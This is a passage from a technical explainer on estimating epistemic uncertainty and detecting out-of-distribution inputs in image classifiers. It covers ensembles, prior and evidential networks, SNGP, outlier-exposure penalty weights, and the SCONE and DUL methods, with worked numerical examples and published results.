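The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It represents epistemic uncertainty because it is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The table gives an example in bits with two members and two labels.

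| Members' probabilities for "waterbird" | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The last row could describe a familiar photograph or an unfamiliar one that misleads both members in the same way. Mutual information detects a lack of knowledge only if the members' predictions differ wherever the training data don't settle the answer.

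### Ensembles and random priors

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced *deep ensembles* in 2017. A developer trains several copies of a network on the same data with the ordinary loss, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, then averages their predicted probabilities. The loss trains all the copies towards the same answers on the training data. On other inputs, their answers depend partly on the starting weights and may differ. But unlike D-BAT, deep ensembles don't train the copies to disagree on those inputs, so they can all learn the same misleading pattern.

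Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) added *randomised prior functions* to make ensemble members start from different guesses. Each member is the sum of two networks. One keeps its random starting weights, while the other is trained so that the sum fits the data.

Suppose the correct output for a training input is 3. In member A, the fixed network outputs 2, so the trainable one learns to add 1. In member B, the fixed network outputs −1, so the trainable one learns to add 4. On an unfamiliar input, the fixed networks output 5 and −4. If the trainable networks still add 1 and 4, the members predict 6 and 0. Their disagreement shrinks if the trainable networks offset the difference between the fixed ones on that input. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, a version that also adds noise to the labels gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

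Neither method needs outliers, but both multiply the compute needed for training and prediction by the number of members. Developers also use ensembles of reward models to penalise uncertain rewards when they train language models.

### A distribution over probabilities

A single network can represent the same distinction if it outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The usual choice is the *Dirichlet* distribution, which has a positive parameter $\alpha_k$, called a concentration, for each class. With $\alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the average probability of class $k$ is $m_k = \alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and its variance is $m_k(1-m_k)/(\alpha_0+1)$. Multiplying all the concentrations by the same factor greater than 1 leaves the averages unchanged but narrows the distribution around them.

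| | Concentrations (1, 1, 1) | Concentrations (10, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of each class | 33% | 33% |
| Standard deviation of each probability | 24 points | 8 points |
| Total entropy | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Average entropy | 1.20 bits | 1.54 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.38 bits | 0.05 bits |

With Dirichlet parameters (1, 1, 1), every combination of three class probabilities is equally plausible, so the output gives no information about which label fits. Parameters of (10, 10, 10) express fairly high confidence that the labels are about equally likely, as for an ambiguous photograph. An ordinary softmax would assign each class a probability of one third in both cases.

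Malinin and Gales (2018) trained *prior networks* to produce such outputs using outliers. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{in}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The target $\hat\alpha$ for a labelled photograph is concentrated on the correct class, for example (101, 1, 1), and the developer chooses how strongly. The target for outliers is (1, 1, 1). Outlier exposure would accept (10, 10, 10) for an outlier too, because it only asks for equal average probabilities. A later method, DUL, uses this separation to raise distributional uncertainty without raising total uncertainty.

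The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters for ambiguous photographs. Suppose half the labels for one kind of photograph are "cat" and half are "dog", with target concentrations of (101, 1) and (1, 101). The best single output under the loss above is about (0.21, 0.21). Concentrations below 1 put most of the probability near the two extremes, which implies that one label is certainly right without indicating which. The output therefore looks like ignorance rather than ambiguity. In 2019 Malinin and Gales reversed the order, which makes the best output the average of the targets, (51, 51), and correctly describes a photograph that is equally likely to get either label.

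### Evidence without outliers

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trained a network to produce the same kind of output without using outliers in training, and called the method *evidential deep learning*. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and the class's concentration is that evidence plus 1. With no evidence for any of three classes, the concentrations are (1, 1, 1). The uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by $\alpha_0$, so it is 100% for (1, 1, 1) and 10% for (10, 10, 10).

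The loss starts from the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its average over the Dirichlet is

$$\sum_k (y_k - m_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_k \frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{\alpha_0+1}.$$

A second term removes the evidence for the correct class, then penalises the divergence of the result from (1, 1, 1). Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, so that the network can learn the classes before the penalty takes full effect.

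The network is supposed to output high evidence on the training data and low evidence elsewhere, but the loss includes no points from elsewhere. Hein and colleagues' result for ReLU networks suggests that the evidence may not stay low there. Far enough along a straight line from the origin, each output is linear in the distance, and the original method sets negative outputs to zero. The evidence for each class therefore eventually becomes zero, stays constant or grows without limit. If it grows for even one class, the uncertainty score falls towards zero as the input moves away from the data.

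### Distance from the training data

*SNGP*, from 2020, changes the network's design so that its uncertainty depends on an input's distance from the training examples. It replaces the last layer with an approximate *Gaussian process*, a model whose predictions return to a prior far from those examples.

Suppose there is one noise-free training example, where the logit for "dog" against "cat" is 4. With a standard Gaussian kernel of width 1, the predicted logit at distance $d$ is $4e^{-d^2/2}$, and its variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$.

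| Distance | Logit | Probability of "dog" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 92% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 63% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 51% | 1.00 |

The probabilities use the average logit alone. Taking the variance into account would bring them still closer to 50%.

The last layer receives only features, so this works only if the earlier layers keep the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of familiar ones. SNGP limits how much those layers can compress distances. A residual block outputs $x + g(x)$. If the values of $g$ at any two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs, the block can at worst halve that distance. *Spectral normalisation*, which caps how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, enforces such a limit on $g$.

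Ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000, so the worst-case guarantee is weak for a deep network. The distance between inputs is also an imperfect measure of how much they differ in meaning. A photograph of a dog can differ in more pixels from a slightly shifted copy of itself than from a photograph of a different animal in the same pose.

### Wide predictions around the data

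Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) developed *noise-contrastive priors*, mainly for models that predict numbers. The method adds noise to each training input, then trains the model to bring its uncertainty about its average prediction at the noisy input closer to a wide prior. The loss is the usual loss on the labelled example plus a weighted divergence from the prior to the model's output at the noisy input.

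In the earlier blood-pressure example, the prior was a reduction of 8 points, give or take 5. If the model predicts 14, give or take 1, for an age just outside the data, the divergence is 28.4 nats. If it still predicts 14 but widens the margin to 5, the divergence falls to 0.72. The loss therefore penalises a narrow margin much more than a different average.

This is a form of outlier exposure in which the outliers are made by adding noise to training inputs, and the model is trained towards a prior instead of equal probabilities. Some noisy inputs still fall within the training data, where the labelled examples narrow the margin again. The method relies on the model's caution just outside the data extending to points farther away. Hendrycks and colleagues found that noise makes poor outliers for photographs.

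The methods need different material for training:

| Method | Sign of ignorance | Outside points used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | disagreement between members | none |
| Randomised prior functions | disagreement between members | none |
| Prior network | low concentrations | auxiliary outliers |
| Evidential learning | little total evidence | none |
| SNGP | distance from the training features | none |
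| Noise-contrastive priors | wide margin around the prediction | training inputs with added noise |

### Rewarding uncertainty about mistakes

Other losses use the model's own errors to train it when to be unsure. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, sort the answers in each batch by whether they are right and whether they are certain, meaning that their entropy is below a threshold. The model should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. If it does this on eight answers out of ten, the added loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22, and if it does so on all ten, the loss is zero. Counts have no useful gradient, so the actual loss replaces them with smooth weights based on confidence and entropy. The threshold is the midpoint between the average entropy on right answers and on wrong ones, measured during the first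 few epochs.

*Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2024) starts from a trained network and sorts its training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. It adds the entropy of the network's prediction to the cross-entropy loss for right examples and subtracts it for wrong ones, using equal numbers of both in each batch. With two classes, the loss on a wrong example is lowest when the correct label has a probability of about 78%, so training still moves the network towards the right answer but stops short of certainty. The method sorts the examples again on each pass, so once the network gets an example right, the entropy is added to its loss instead of subtracted.

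Both papers report better uncertainty estimates than competing methods, including on shifted images. But their losses use total entropy, which doesn't separate uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to an ambiguous image. Training with these losses also requires errors on the training data, and a network that fits nearly all of that data makes few.

### Calibration as images get worse

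The first large comparison of these approaches under distribution shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), is now mainly of historical interest. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Besides ensembles, the methods included *dropout*, which switches off random units on each of many passes and averages the results, and *variational inference*, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight. They also tried dividing a single network's logits by a constant tuned on clean data.

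Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew. The table gives the median and upper-quartile expected calibration error across the corrupted datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Single network, tuned logits | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
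| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

In the median case on CIFAR-10, dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble. Under severe corruption, the ensemble was better calibrated and was also the most accurate method. Five members were enough for most of the ensemble's gain. Tuning the logits on clean data helped under mild corruption but much less under severe corruption. For a model that predicts ad clicks, this tuning made the Brier score slightly worse.

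The results on unknown classes were less encouraging. With most methods, a classifier for handwritten digits gave confident wrong answers when shown letters. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

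Some of the rankings depended on how well each method had been trained. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to train on larger problems and left it out of their ImageNet results. Krishnan and Tickoo later trained it on ImageNet by choosing the starting values and the prior more carefully.

### Whether an ensemble beats one larger network

Ensembles might do well under distribution shift because their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, or because an ensemble is a better model. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

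They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is 0 when one class has a probability of 100%. An ensemble's uncertainty then equals the variance between its members' predictions, summed over the classes, plus the members' average uncertainty. For the members at 99% and 1%, this is $0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50$.

If disagreement among an ensemble's members detects shift, the members should disagree more on shifted photographs than on ordinary ones about which each member is just as unsure. Abe and colleagues tested this on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on shifted photographs overall. But at the same level of individual uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant, which means a single member's uncertainty already captured most of the shift.

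The variance between the members' predictions also measures how much averaging them lowers the Brier score. Whatever the correct label, the variance equals the members' average score minus the ensemble's score. If the member at 99% is right, the two members' scores are 0.0002 and 1.9602, which average 0.9802. The ensemble's prediction of 50% scores 0.5, and the difference, 0.4802, is the variance.

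Making a single network larger improved predictions on the same images by similar amounts to ensembling. One WideResNet and an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly equal Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of photographs of the same classes. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were correlated across images, at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

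Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary photographs largely predicted accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles, including those that combined different architectures, followed the same trend as single networks. Ensembling does make a model more reliable under covariate shift, but apparently by no more than its better performance on ordinary photographs would predict.

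This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the width of their networks and saw no improvement under moderate or severe corruption. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance on ordinary data, while Ovadia and colleagues enlarged theirs by a fixed amount, which needn't have made one network as good as ten. Abe and colleagues accept that finding a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and recommend choosing between them mainly by how much computation each needs.

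All the shifted photographs in these experiments belonged to known classes, so the results do not show whether disagreement between ensemble members helps to detect unknown classes. For covariate shift, a developer with enough compute for one large network has little reason to prefer an ensemble.

### Whether a loss can reward honest ignorance

Training with ordinary losses such as cross-entropy encourages a model to report the true label probabilities, because those probabilities minimise the expected loss. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) ask whether any loss does the same for a distribution over probabilities. At a minimum, they require the reported uncertainty to fall as the number of examples grows and, with unlimited examples, to reach zero, with the distribution concentrated on the correct probabilities.

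Averaging an ordinary loss over the Dirichlet fails the first requirement. If the first of three classes is correct, the averaged Brier score from evidential learning is 0.83 for the output (1, 1, 1) and 0.69 for (10, 10, 10). Both outputs give the correct class a probability of one third, but the second has a lower loss because its distribution is narrower. The same holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. After a single coin toss that lands heads, the prediction that minimises such a loss is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

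Evidential learning tries to prevent this with a penalty for moving away from (1, 1, 1). With cross-entropy and a full penalty of weight $\lambda$ on each example, the best output has a simple form. If $\hat p_k$ is the observed share of label $k$, we minimise

$$\sum_k \hat p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}[-\log \theta_k] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

over all distributions $Q$. The solution is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\hat p_k/\lambda}$, a Dirichlet with concentrations $1 + \hat p_k/\lambda$. The number of examples doesn't appear in it.

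For a coin that lands heads half the time, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives (6, 6), or a 50% chance of heads, give or take 14 points. This is the correct Bayesian answer after ten tosses. After a million tosses, the margin should be 0.05 points, but minimising the loss still gives 14. Even unlimited data wouldn't shrink the margin, because the penalty is applied to every example.

Setting $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of tosses would restore the Bayesian answer but, as Bengs and colleagues point out, the developer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In a classifier, it is also unclear what number should replace the number of tosses. It would have to reflect how many training photographs are similar enough to the one being classified to determine its label, which is roughly what the model's epistemic uncertainty is meant to reveal.

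Their simulation shows how much the best prediction depends on $\lambda$. They used the Brier score to compute the best prediction for a fair coin and measured that prediction's entropy in bits, where 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means that every chance of heads is equally plausible.

| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
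| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

For the three larger weights, the uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, contrary to the formula above. The entropies depend almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of tosses, as they would if the penalty counted once for the whole dataset. The simulation is therefore good evidence that $\lambda$ determines the reported uncertainty, but not that the uncertainty stays constant as data accumulate. A coin that lands heads 5% of the time gave almost the same entropy at large sample sizes, although 100,000 tosses determine its chance of heads more than twice as precisely.

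A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), extends the negative result, concluding that no meaningful loss of this type seems to make a learner report its true beliefs about the probabilities. This is because the training data contains only the label that occurred, not its probability, and a single label isn't enough to determine how uncertain the model should have been.

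### Replies to the objection

These methods can be useful for flagging inputs even when their margins are wrong. They are usually defended on performance, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers claim state-of-the-art results for them in OOD detection, resistance to adversarial attacks and choosing which examples to label next. But good detection scores don't show that "give or take 14 points" is a real margin. A model whose margins are all wrong by the same factor can still have a perfect AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked.

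Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that evidential methods can succeed at such tasks despite quantifying uncertainty poorly. They suggest including uncertainty about the model itself, which improves both the estimates and the results on representative tasks. However, this needs extra computation, which a single network was mainly attractive for avoiding.

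Ensembles largely avoid the objection because each member minimises an ordinary loss and nobody trains the disagreement between members directly. Prior networks avoid part of it because their loss sets (1, 1, 1) as the correct output for an outlier, which rewards the model for reporting ignorance there. But the developer chooses those outliers, so the output indicates whether an input resembles them, not how much the model has learned.

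### More data, less uncertainty

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would eventually stop detecting outliers. As a model trains on more familiar data, its uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks, but unfamiliar inputs don't become any rarer.

To demonstrate this, they took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer to three classes: aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. This layer has a Gaussian distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of an ordinary last layer with fixed weights.

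A model's epistemic uncertainty can shrink even far from its training data. Suppose $y = wx$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, the prior for $w$ also has a standard deviation of 1, and all $N$ training examples are at $x = 1$. The epistemic standard deviation of the prediction at $x = 10$ is then $10/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is 5 with three examples, 1 with 99 and 0.1 with 9,999. It shrinks because the model assumes a straight line through the origin, so examples at $x = 1$ also determine the prediction at $x = 10$.

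Li and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when the features are fixed and the last layer is simple, but their argument does not hold for all models. In the Gaussian process from the SNGP example, the variance at distance 3 stays above 0.999 no matter how many examples we add at distance 0. A large neural network can also fit all its familiar data in many ways that differ on unfamiliar inputs, so even unlimited familiar data may not determine its answers on those inputs. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike their ensembles, gave more variance on OOD inputs even after they controlled for noise in the observations.

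Their earlier finding, that a network can give dogs almost the same features as cats, is harder to address. A Gaussian process fitted to those features, however flexible, would treat most dogs as close to the training data and report little uncertainty about them.

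## Setting the strength of the penalty and measuring its cost under shift

A developer might choose the penalty weight λ by raising it until the model detects outliers well, stopping early if accuracy on ordinary test photographs starts to fall. This accuracy check can miss serious damage, because a network can stay accurate on clean photographs of dogs but become much worse on noisy ones.

### What a larger weight buys

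In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers with a range of weights for two penalties: the uniform target from outlier exposure, which they call entropy regularisation, and the energy loss. The outliers came from ImageNet-RC, a version of ImageNet with the images shrunk. The table gives the error rate on test photographs of known classes with added random noise (a covariate shift) and FPR95 on unknown classes.

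| Penalty | λ | Error on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| Uniform target | 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
| Uniform target | 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| Uniform target | 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
| Uniform target | 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |
| Energy loss | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
| Energy loss | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| Energy loss | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
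| Energy loss | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| Energy loss | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

The two rows with λ = 0 have different FPR95 figures because the detector uses the maximum softmax probability in one and energy in the other.

With the uniform target, most of the improvement in detection comes at the smallest weight. A λ of 0.0005 lowers FPR95 by 27 points and adds 4 points of error. Raising λ a thousandfold, to the 0.5 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images, lowers FPR95 by less than 3 further points and adds another 5 points of error.

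Whether a stronger penalty is worthwhile depends on the ratio of outliers to noisy photographs that the system receives. If accepting an outlier is as bad as mislabelling a noisy photograph, raising the penalty strength from 0 to 0.0005 is worthwhile when there are at least 15 outliers for every 100 noisy photographs. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.005 requires about 95 outliers per 100, and raising it from 0.005 to 0.05 requires about 380. These figures are rough because the detector would also send some of the noisy photographs to a person, including some that the network labels correctly.

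Setting λ to 0.0001 for the energy loss lowers FPR95 by 6 points and hardly changes the error rate, but above 0.001 the error rate climbs quickly. Values of λ aren't comparable between the two penalties, because the energy loss squares the distance to a threshold and can be far larger.

The formula for the best prediction under outlier exposure helps explain why such a small weight can work. For inputs that occur only among the outliers, the best prediction is 10% for each of ten classes, for any positive λ. The weight matters for inputs that could come from either source. Suppose a noisy photograph of a dog is 1,000 times as likely among the outliers as among the labelled photographs. With λ = 0.0005, the best prediction is 70% for "dog" and 3.3% for each other class. With λ = 0.5, it is 10.2% for "dog" and 10.0% for each other class. "Dog" still has the highest probability, so a perfectly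 trained network would make no extra errors, but a small inaccuracy in a real network can reverse a lead of 0.2 percentage points.

### Damage that clean photographs don't reveal

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison uses a fixed λ of 0.5 for the uniform target. Its CIFAR-10 network without a penalty mislabels 12.65% of noisy photographs, compared with 9.55% in the sweep, so figures from the two experiments shouldn't be combined. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning with the uniform target. TIN-597 is a set of outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-800 contains the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-200.

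| Known classes | Outliers | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.11% → 96.04% | 87.35% → 72.57% | 41.96% → 6.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 96.11% → 95.94% | 87.35% → 80.51% | 41.96% → 11.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.99% → 80.21% | 55.95% → 45.48% | 74.63% → 22.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.99% → 80.15% | 55.95% → 46.25% | 74.63% → 26.88% |
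| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 85.15% → 84.92% | 74.84% → 74.75% | 58.23% → 53.62% |

In the first row, accuracy falls by less than 0.1 points on clean photographs and by almost 15 points on noisy ones. The drop on noisy photographs also varies, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five runs.

On ImageNet-200, the penalty does almost no damage but helps little. Scoring the original network by energy, without extra training, gives an FPR95 of 51.94%, which is better than the penalty achieves. The CIFAR results may also exaggerate the problem, because some of the outliers belong to CIFAR-10's own classes. Zhang and colleagues state that outliers shouldn't belong to known classes, but they describe ImageNet-RC as containing all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include trucks and many breeds of dog. ImageNet-800 has no such overlap.

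Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also falls with TIN-597, which leaves out the known classes. Li and colleagues used the same outliers to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from scratch with a λ of 0.5, then tested it on corrupted photographs and on two other collections of the same classes, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on these sets was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs also fell noticeably, which it did not in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Detection improved for most unknown classes but not for handwritten digits. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the outliers do, so the network may have become less confident on anything that resembles a shrunken ImageNet photograph.

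Zhang and colleagues also tested 15 standard kinds of corruption. With ImageNet-RC outliers, the uniform target raised the average error on CIFAR-10 from 23.64% to 32.42%. The error rate rose from 42.35% to 81.99% on photographs blurred as if through frosted glass, but only from 5.09% to 5.82% on brightened photographs, and it fell slightly on photographs with altered contrast. A developer who tested only brightness and contrast would find almost no increase in error.

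The choice of outliers also affects which alterations sharply raise the error rate. On JPEG-compressed photographs, the error rate rose from 18.61% to 21.37% with ImageNet-RC but to 41.25% with TIN-597. With the energy loss and TIN-597, it reached 51.31%. A likely reason is that the TIN-597 images contain compression artefacts that CIFAR images lack, so the network learned to treat these artefacts as a sign of an outlier. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a developer can guard against this by compressing and resizing the training images and the outliers in the same way.

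### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues argue that the uniform target conflicts with accuracy under shift by its nature. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the cross-entropy for shifted photographs of known classes:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{shift}} \;\ge\; C \;-\; \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\sqrt{H(\mathcal{U};p(z)) - \log K} \;-\; 2d$$

Here $z$ is an input from an unknown class, $H(\mathcal{U};p)$ is the outlier exposure loss, and $C$ is a constant. The bound rises as the outlier exposure loss falls. The number $d$ measures how differently the network can treat shifted photographs and inputs from unknown classes. For two classifiers of the given type, the distance between their predictions on an input is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. The gap for that pair is the average distance over shifted photographs minus the average over unknown classes, and $d$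 is the largest gap for any pair.

The proof has five steps:

1. Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution equals $\log K$ plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, because $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k = \log K + \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k}$. Subtracting $\log K$ from the loss therefore leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)$.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance between $p$ and equal probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)/2}$. A low outlier loss therefore forces nearly equal probabilities on unknown classes.
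3. Compare the network with a classifier that always gives equal probabilities. By the definition of $d$, the network's average distance from equal probabilities on shifted photographs is at most its average distance on unknown classes plus $d$.
4. If the correct label is certain, it lies at a distance of $1 - 1/K$ from equal probabilities. A prediction close to equal probabilities must therefore be far from the correct label.
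5. Cross-entropy is at least twice the distance from the correct label, minus 1. Substituting the earlier steps gives the theorem, with $C = 1 - 2/K$ when labels are certain.

For ten classes, $C$ is 0.8. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound is uninformative whenever the two subtracted terms add up to 0.8 or more. Even if the network gives all classes equal probability on every unknown input, the bound is uninformative once $d$ reaches 0.4. With two classes, if the labels are certain, $C$ is zero and the bound is always uninformative.

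Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large $d$ makes the bound trivial, but argue that unknown classes are very diverse and that some closely resemble shifted photographs of known classes. But $d$ depends on averages, so a few close resemblances aren't enough to make it small. Suppose a share $s$ of the unknown inputs look exactly like shifted photographs and the rest look nothing like them. For a very flexible network, $d = 1 - s$, and the bound is trivial unless $s$ is more than 60%.

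Another, more basic problem is that the bound is above zero only if no network of the given type can do both jobs perfectly: being certain and correct on noisy photographs, and giving equal probabilities on unknown classes. If a network could, comparing it with one that always gives equal probabilities would show that $d$ is at least 0.9, and the bound would not be above zero. The theorem doesn't show that this condition holds for the networks people use. The experiments are better evidence of a conflict, since they show that training with the penalty often fails to find a network that does both well.

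The theorem also concerns cross-entropy rather than accuracy. A network that always gives the correct class a probability of 10.2% and every other class slightly less has a high cross-entropy but perfect accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent on the energy loss produces equal class probabilities, even though the loss doesn't require them. The gradient on each logit is proportional to that class's probability, so if "truck" has 90% and each other class has 1.1%, the loss pushes the "truck" logit down 81 times as hard. In their measurements, fine-tuning with ImageNet-RC outliers raised the average entropy of CIFAR-10 predictions on shifted photographs from 0.11 to 1.05 nats. With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, yet accuracy on noisy photographs still fell from 87.35% to 83.67%, so flatter predictions don't explain all of the drop in accuracy.

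### SCONE: a margin around the familiar data

One way to avoid hand-tuning λ is to limit error rates instead. WOODS trains a model to flag as many unlabelled inputs as possible while keeping false alarms and classification errors below set limits. These limits are easier to choose than a weight, but they apply only to familiar, unaltered examples. If the unlabelled inputs include cars in the snow, the model improves its training score by flagging them too.

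SCONE, from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), adds a margin to prevent this. Both methods flag an input when its energy is above zero. WOODS requires labelled examples to have energy below zero, whereas SCONE requires it to be below a chosen negative number. This pushes the detector's boundary away from the labelled examples, so altered photographs near them should be less likely to be flagged.

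A two-class example shows how the margin could also protect accuracy. Suppose the logits are $g/2$ for "car" and $-g/2$ for "deer", so the sign of $g$ determines the answer. The energy is $-\ln(e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2})$, which is −2.02 when $g$ is 4. If a labelled car is classified correctly and has energy below −2.02, its $g$ is above 4, so snow that changes $g$ by less than 4 can't change the answer. However, a network can also lower its energy by multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1. This multiplies the change that snow causes in $g$ by the same constant, so the classifier is no more robust than before.

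Bai and colleagues tested SCONE with handwritten digits as the known classes. The unlabelled data combined ordinary digits, altered digits and photographs of clothing. Accuracy on altered digits was 96.51% with SCONE and 88.10% with WOODS, and both methods detected almost all the clothing. On altered CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 84.69% with SCONE and 52.76% with WOODS. WOODS is a weak baseline for this purpose because training on unlabelled data that includes altered photographs pushes it to reject such photographs. Much of SCONE's advantage may come from undoing this effect.

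Zhang and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, ran SCONE without altered photographs in its training data. With ImageNet-RC outliers, its accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs was 78.80%, compared with 87.35% for the network without a penalty. This suggests that the margin alone doesn't protect against alterations missing from the unlabelled data, though Bai and colleagues didn't intend SCONE to be used this way.

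### DUL: leaving the class probabilities alone

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning), is designed to help the detector identify outliers without changing the classifier's answers. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as a prior network does. Fine-tuning then widens this distribution for outliers and penalises any change in the average class probabilities.

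For example, a three-class network might give an outlier the concentrations (80, 10, 10), which means a probability of 80% for the first class, give or take 4 points. DUL would train it towards something like (8, 1, 1), which keeps the 80% but widens the margin to 12 points. The detector flags the outlier because of the wider margin, and the classifier still gives the same answer.

The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC outliers. The last two rows add DUL's term for preserving class probabilities to the older penalties.

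| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Uniform target | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy loss | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| SCONE | 95.96% | 78.80% | 7.02% |
| DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |
| Uniform target, probabilities preserved | 96.10% | 87.41% | 29.56% |
| Energy loss, probabilities preserved | 95.19% | 87.45% | 6.17% |

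Most of the protection seems to come from preserving the probabilities, not from the Dirichlet distribution. The energy loss with this term does almost as well as DUL on detection and noisy photographs, although it loses about one point of accuracy on clean photographs. The combination works because lowering all the logits together raises the energy without changing any probability. The uniform target can't benefit in the same way because it works only by changing the probabilities.

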